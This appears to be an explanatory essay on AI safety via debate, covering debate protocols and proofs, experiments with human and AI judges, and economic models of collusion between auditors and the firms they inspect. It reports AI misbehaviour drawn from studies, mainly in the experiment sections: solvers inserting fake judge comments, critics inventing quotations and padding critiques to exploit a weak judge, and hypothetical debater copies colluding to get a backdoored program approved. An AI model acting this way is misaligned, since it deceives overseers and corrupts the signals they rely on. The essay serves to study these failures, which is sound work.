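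Tullock's objection is weaker the easier it is to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. If the court can't tell good arguments from bad, two litigants in a lottery contest over an $8 claim spend $2 each, and the one in the right wins half the time. If a dollar spent on the truth counts three times as much as a dollar spent on a falsehood, each spends $1.50 and the one in the right wins three times out of four. If it counts nine times as much, each spends 72 cents and the one in the right wins nine times out of ten. A judge who is harder to mislead therefore reaches better verdicts, and the litigants waste less money. AI might make arguments cheaper, but if it did so for both sides, the verdicts would not improve.

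### The debate game

People train AI models partly by rating their answers, which works badly when nobody can tell whether an answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models against each other instead. Both see a question and give answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, users can take the first answer without running a debate, because a model that expected to defend its answers should have learned to give good ones.

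Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two models recommend a holiday: Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't know either point but can follow both. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, so the debate can concentrate on the weakest.

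Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how short such a debate can be. There are 18 primes up to 64. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob challenges that one. Alice then has to split the challenged half in the same way:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
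|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

The judge has to check six additions and notice that 57 is 3 × 19. If Alice had given the right counts throughout, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The possible challenges form a tree with 64 endpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ would take 300 rounds, even though 2³⁰⁰ is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

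### What a judge can settle with an opponent present

Complexity theorists group problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge who can only make quick checks and has a single adviser can settle problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer comes with a short proof that is easy to check. For example, a large sudoku is hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid.

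Many other true answers have no known short proof. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game that lasts at most 40 moves. To prove that a first move wins, an adviser would have to show a good reply to everything Black might do. With ten options for each of Black's 20 moves, this means up to 10²⁰ lines of play. If two ideal players are available, the judge can instead watch them play one game. White will win that game if White can force a win, and otherwise Black will prevent it. The judge only has to know the rules and see whether White won.

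With two ideal debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One debater, Alice, writes down what the computer's memory contains halfway through the calculation, which is why the memory has to be modest. The other, Bob, says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. About 20 rounds narrow a calculation of a million steps to a single step that the judge can check. PSPACE contains all of NP, and theorists generally expect it to be much larger.

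Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single adviser can in theory do as well as two debaters if the judge asks randomly chosen follow-up questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this doesn't carry over to human judges. Shamir's method needs the whole calculation in mathematical form, and nobody can write human judgement that way, whereas debate only needs the human to answer questions. But the paper also finds that one adviser is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong, because the judge can then spot-check.

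Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy. The result assumes that the debaters can solve any problem and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Whether judges are that reliable is a question for experiments.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which of Alice's counts were wrong. A real model might detect that an argument has a flaw without being able to find it. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after dishonest debaters in experiments had discovered that they could use such arguments.

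Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, but he doesn't know which range to challenge. Whichever one he picks, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim. After hundreds of rounds they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

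Alice may not know where the factors are either. The judge also can't side with Bob just because he insists there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but the debaters can no longer save work by following a single branch.

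### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. Alice also breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it under an agreed rule.
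3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. For example, Bob may say that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the results into an answer to the question. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. This penalises Bob for estimates that don't fit together.
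5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. Once the subclaims are simple enough, the human judge settles one directly, and Alice gains or loses depending on whether Bob's estimate was off in the direction Alice named.

Alice also gets a reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Later rounds have higher stakes, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob out recovers any earlier losses.

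Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and the judge decides whether that subclaim is true. Nine times out of ten Alice gains 0.1 points, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero and obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

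But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so an honest Alice gains little by catching the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. When a conclusion depends on all ten subclaims being true, *ρ* is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can make it certain that one is false.

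Conclusions that rest on a clear majority of the evidence are more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies show that a drug works. To deny that most of the studies show this, Bob has to say that at least ten of the 40 are wrong. Even if he spreads the doubt evenly, he has to give each of the 40 a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. Alice can then pick a study on which Bob is at least 25 percentage points off.

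Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, she will earn at least a certain average score, however powerful Bob is. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with a limited multiple of her computing power can keep her score down, even if the argument is unstable. Alice therefore answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the right equilibrium. However, a true claim loses if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument.

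The "limited multiple" can be very large because the bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ* for *q* subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for 60 studies. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find one. The 2025 version also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

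### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that relies on the same stability assumption. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates *ρ*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with better odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one. The human judge checks the last subclaim.

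Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If most of the papers don't, then at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of picking one of them at random. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. With a limit of 4 on *ρ*, Alice would lose for making such a fragile argument. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the papers, not which ones are wrong.

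The chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/*ρᵈ* in a debate with *d* rounds. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three rounds, that chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Checking every end point could take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. The guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate only guarantees good results on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's.

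Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can only query human judgements and not examine how they are made. This leaves out many important claims. A program is secure only if no part of it has a vulnerability, and a number is prime only if no range contains a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest overlapping tests for software, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test, and machine-checked proofs for mathematics.

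### Why debaters gain nothing by colluding

All of these protocols rely on both debaters wanting to win. Within one debate, if Alice's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, Bob's falls to 30%, so no deal can help them both the way price fixing can help two sellers. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) points out that in zero-sum games, even players who coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, end up at a Nash equilibrium.

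Irving and colleagues conclude that repeating the debate doesn't change the best way to play, even if the debaters remember past debates. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to take turns winning with false answers. Each wins half the time, the same as if they were evenly matched and debated honestly. If Bob breaks the deal by refuting Alice today, the worst she can do in return is debate at full strength from then on, which still leaves him winning half the time. Sellers who agree to keep prices high, by contrast, have a reason to keep their agreement, because a price war would leave them poorer.

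The argument shows that each debater can gain by breaking a deal, but it does not show that keeping the deal would hurt them. This matters if the same model plays both sides, which Irving and colleagues suggest to keep the debaters evenly matched. One copy always wins and the other loses, so their combined score is the same whatever they say. A copy whose goal is to raise only its own score still has a reason to refute the other, but one whose goal is to raise their combined score does not. Training that rewards each copy for its own wins favours the first goal but does not guarantee it.

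Collusion can become attractive if the model cares about something besides the score. Suppose each copy values winning at 1 point and getting a program with a hidden back door approved at 2 points. Bob gets 1 point by exposing the back door and winning, but 2 by keeping quiet and losing. The official scores are still zero-sum, but both copies want the program approved. They may be able to collude without communicating, since each can expect the other to reason the same way.

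Changing the rewards can also give the debaters a shared interest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, so the debaters could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded. They also warn that a capable model might hack the system so that both sides win forever. A debater could win by reporting the other's attempt, but this protects the judge only if that debater prefers a single win to winning forever.

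Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This wouldn't help if both debaters wanted the judge to believe the same lie. They also suggest training models against opponents from different stages of training, so that the models don't lose the ability to catch lies once their current opponents are all honest. These opponents might also have less in common than two copies of the same model, although they could still share an aim that formed early in training.

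## AI debate in experiments: what the judge adds and how the judge fails

The proofs about debate assume a reliable judge, and experimenters test that assumption by staging debates about questions whose answers they already know. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer with no opponent.

In experiments from 2022 to 2024, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. In early experiments, debates between people over a long story, lasting one or two turns, did not make judges more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models debated stories hidden from the judges. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. That year, another group found that debate had weak or no effects when AI judges could see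 the same material as the debaters. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges clearly more accurate, but training did improve accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), where the stories were again hidden from the judges.

### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the solver defended its work alone.

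They scored the judges on a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A judge that approved everything Claude Opus 4.6 wrote would be right 60.8% of the time but would score only 38 out of 100. Debate raised the score clearly in three of the five pairings they tested:

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the claims, consultancy | Judge checked the claims, debate |
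|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The checking rates come only from verdicts that turned out to be right. In the two pairings at the bottom, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem, and the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time alone and the critic 85%, the judge gains 15 percentage points just by copying the critic, but it gains nothing if the critic is also right 70% of the time. Poor checking by the judge and the lack of a better critic occurred in the same pairings, so it isn't possible to tell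 from five pairings which matters more.

Most of the improvement came from judges catching more errors. In the three successful pairings, they approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests. A June update by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly its rate of right verdicts, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect "rubber stamping", but problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

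The update also shows that consultancy can make a judge do worse. On maths problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 75 when it saw only the solution and 68 after the solver had defended it at length. After a debate, the judge scored 75, no better than with the solution alone.

### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate.

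Five experiments involved 507 people. Among the roughly 90 who judged an ordinary debate alone, the share picking the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Consultancy made no clear difference, as 51.3% were right before it and 48.8% after.

The 16-point rise probably overstates what people learned. The debate group started well below 50%, and people who are only guessing would tend to move back towards 50% on a second try. In a group this size, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. However, more confident people were right more often. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% overall.

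Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. Without debate, the commercial models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start with a general belief about the topic, either true or false. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. But the judges had instructions both to hold a belief and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

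### Manipulative styles

A debater's style can change human judges' verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 debates about four detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent character, the one readers of the story had most often suspected. The judges had not read the stories and relied on what the debaters told them.

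In 64 of the debates, one side argued manipulatively by relying on first impressions, writing at greater length, using logical fallacies or filling its case with jargon. That side accused the real culprit in some debates but not in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, using a manipulative style instead of a plain one raised a side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), for example from 50% to about 59%. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

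Only 30% of participants could identify which side had been manipulative. Those participants picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, though careful readers may just be more likely to cite it.

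Participants were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This gap is harder to interpret because the speaking order never changed within a story. With only four stories, two of them may just have been harder.

Liu and colleagues told the models which styles to use and kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation selected because it worked, and ordinary debates may contain less of it. But if longer arguments win more often, reinforcement learning makes them more common even when nobody tells the model to write them.

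### Training against a weak judge

Developers can train one AI on another's verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The trained model may then learn judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

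Alice writes a solution, and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A single model learns both roles, while the judge stays the same throughout.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's score kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell.

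With Bob, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the model trained on the true answers. The 2.1-point gain is roughly 45% of the gap between those last two figures, but the percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. Avoiding the decline is more useful than the small gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

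### How the critic won by writing more

These results depend on a word limit. In early trials without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute his wins to the judge's bias towards longer arguments.

During training, the model writes several critiques of the same solution and becomes more likely to write critiques like the ones that win more votes. If the judge is slightly more likely to believe a longer critique, the next batch will be longer on average, and the longest of those will win again. Bob's score doesn't penalize length, so he has no reason to stop adding words. He also reads Alice's solution before he writes and can fit his attack to it, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make.

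If the critic always wins, Alice has no incentive to be right. Suppose the judge approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Alice then scores 0.6 points more on average for a right solution than for a wrong one. If Bob's long critiques cut approval to 2% in both cases, her average score is the same either way. This would explain the collapse, although Kenton and colleagues did not trace its cause in detail.

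They then limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. His instructions stated the limit, and he lost points in proportion to any excess. All three limits stabilised training, and Alice reached similar accuracy under each. The limit applies only to the words the judge sees, so Bob can still search for errors in private for as long as he likes, but he has less space to win by other means.

Bob still tried, picking at ambiguities in the wording of problems. When allowed 150 words, he used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues report no results for limits above 150 words, so we don't know at what length the balance breaks down. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because his score depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

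Bob's words can be useful, unlike the spending in a laboratory contest, so capping them has a drawback. Fifty words are enough to report an arithmetic slip, but perhaps not to explain why a proof fails in one unusual case. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that the limit may keep Bob from making substantive criticisms, so that the judge misses subtle flaws in Alice's solutions.

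Training a critic to help the judge reach the right verdict is also difficult. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic, Bob, for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whatever it was. Bob improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones on its own. The researchers suggest that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

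### The judge's attention and trust

Both debaters draw on the judge's attention and trust, and either can use them up. A long critique takes attention away from the solution, and false alarms make it harder for the judge to recognise a real flaw. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) describes how this happens within a single critique. Critics that could not reason privately often listed several supposed flaws and retracted them before finding a real one, by which point the judge had reason to doubt them.

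A weak judge can make the debate itself worse. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, she used capital letters and accused Bob in turn.

Using up the judge's attention doesn't hurt the debaters as a pair, as overfishing hurts people who fish the same lake, because debate is a zero-sum game. It hurts the developer, who wanted correct verdicts. But the developer sets the rules and can ration the judge's attention, while people who share a lake that no one owns have a harder time rationing the fish.

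An unchanging AI judge starts each debate afresh, so earlier debates don't reduce its attention. But a person who has read a hundred exaggerated critiques may have less patience for the next. Neither Carro's nor Liu's experiments could detect this effect, because each participant judged only one debate.

### A critic that exploited the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe a similar training experiment, run at about the same time, in which the judge did worse. They trained a Qwen model on competition maths and used a smaller Llama model as judge. The critic learned to call every solution inadequate, in harsh and emotive language. In a four-turn version, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.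 After about 50 training steps, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions.

The solver's accuracy nevertheless kept rising, and ended higher than with consultancy but lower than with training on true answers. A judge that unfairly rejects right solutions can still reward accuracy if it rejects wrong ones more often. If it approves 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the solver still does better by being right. In Kenton's trials without a word limit, that difference in approval rates may have disappeared.

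The critics in this experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, which is very roughly 575 words and nearly four times Kenton's highest limit. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems Wells and colleagues used, so it had less to learn about solving or criticising them. Wells and colleagues also present results from one random seed, and they spent more time refining the prompts for debate than for consultancy.

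They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead to subtler tricks. A protocol with better theoretical guarantees may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate. They designed the rewards to fit the theory but still reported misaligned incentives.

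Another option is to leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, adding an untrained critic stopped solutions from exploiting the judge, and favouring the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

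Choosing the best of a few dozen attempts applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run, which probably explains part of this disagreement. This selection also can't produce a trick that works on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes whatever the problem. A trained solver may therefore need a critic that keeps learning too.

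### Several judges

Several judges are more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a vote of seven is right 71% of the time. Seven judges are no better than one if they all fall for the same trick.

Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' answers and counted them as votes. When more confident judges' votes counted more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

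AI juries did worse. Voting did not significantly improve the results of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and seven copies did no better than three. Discussion made the copies conform. In panels of three, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

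Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did gain from discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. They did not test voting within mixed panels, which the example above suggests might work better than voting among copies.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes debates that tolerate some wrong judgements. It assumes that the judge errs on only a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater may then tamper with some of the judge's answers, and the other has to make a case that holds up anyway. The hard part is keeping the share of errors small once debaters have learned which questions the judge gets wrong.

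### Why the studies seem to disagree

The experiments differ in who judged, what the judge could see, how the debaters got their positions and whether they had trained against the judge:

| Study | Judge | Evidence hidden from the judge | Positions | Trained against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI | Yes | Assigned | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | No | Chosen by both | No |
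| Carro and colleagues | People and AI | No | Assigned | No |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Yes | Assigned | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI | No | Solver chooses, critic opposes | Yes |
| Wells and colleagues | AI | No | Solver chooses, critic opposes | Yes |

Debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. A judge who can't read the story learns from a debater who has read it. When the judge can see everything, a critic helps only by noticing what the judge overlooked, as in Elasky's three successful pairings. This also fits the difference between human and AI judges in Carro's experiments, because the people rarely knew the disputed facts and the AI judges usually did.

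Assigning positions can make consultancy look worse than it is. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an early AI judge that accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, such a judge is right in 10% of those cases and 90% of the rest, for an average of 50%, which almost any debate would beat.

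Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting both models choose. A commenter on their update objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a "scaffolded grader" than an opponent. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 made debate look better than it was. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in their three successful pairings.

Carro's and Liu's findings about people are also compatible, because a debate can inform its judges on average and still favour the side with the more manipulative style. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared plain debates with manipulative ones.

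Most of the remaining differences come from training. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky's tests or with Kenton's normal judge. But when Kenton and colleagues trained against the weakened judge, a rebuttal from Alice raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals help more when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't check the claims alone.

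None of these studies trained debaters against human judges. The people in Carro's experiments faced models without this training, and Liu's debaters used four styles that the researchers had picked from a list. Debaters trained on human verdicts could learn which styles work best.

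## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

Debaters in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain from a deal, but inspectors and the firms they inspect often do. The owner of a polluting factory wants a clean report, and the inspector may want the owner's money more than an accurate result. Sellers who fix prices are competitors, but this kind of collusion requires only that one party has something to hide and the other has the job of finding it.

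### When a side payment beats the truth

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) models such deals with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In the main example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so the supervisor, a production engineer, takes a sample and reports how many are faulty. The engineer can understate the number. If secret payments were impossible, the owner could pay the engineer a fixed wage, and the engineer would have no reason to lie.

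A fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to tell the truth either. Suppose the worker earns a $100 bonus for every batch the engineer approves, and today's batch is faulty. The worker can offer the engineer $10 to approve it and keep $90. If the owner promises the engineer $40 for each faulty batch reported, $10 is no longer enough, but any payment between $40 and $100 makes both of them better off. At $70, each gains $30, while the owner pays a bonus for a faulty batch and learns nothing from the engineer.

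The owner can prevent the deal in three ways:

1. Raise the reward for honest reports. If the engineer earns $110 for reporting a faulty batch, the worker can't afford to match it. But if the engineer can also invent faults, the reward is a reason to do so, or to demand money from a worker whose parts are sound.
2. Raise the cost of side deals. Suppose the owner would notice cash, so the worker has to pay in favours. If favours that cost the worker $100 are worth only $30 to the engineer, the $40 reward is enough.
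3. Reduce what a false report is worth. If the worker's bonus is only $35, the worker can't offer more than that. But the worker then has less reason to make good parts.

One of Tirole's main conclusions is that an organisation can't safely offer strong rewards, such as large bonuses, when side deals are possible. It tends to fall back on impersonal rules instead.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money. The French sociologist Michel Crozier had found that foremen at a state tobacco monopoly and an accounting agency usually sided with their employees, and that managers struggled to get information from them. People who work together for years find it easier to keep such bargains. Tirole suggested that this is one reason to hire outside consultants and move civil servants around.

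The engineer is useless in the example because the owner has no other information about the parts. If customers later return the faulty ones, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the returns, so that a false report costs the engineer money. The worker might also pay the engineer not to take a sample at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model.

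### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state with a lot of heavy industry, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors could lose their certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

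Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were presumably skipping some measurements, since a plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for them.

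The researchers worked with the board to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they moved 233 of these, chosen at random, to the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
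3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare reported with measured pollution in both groups:

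| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. The auditors were making up numbers. If the plants had really been just under the limit, perhaps because they aimed to comply as cheaply as possible, the repeat checks would have found them there too.

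The new system cut the gap between reported and measured compliance by about 80%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

### From honest reports to cleaner plants

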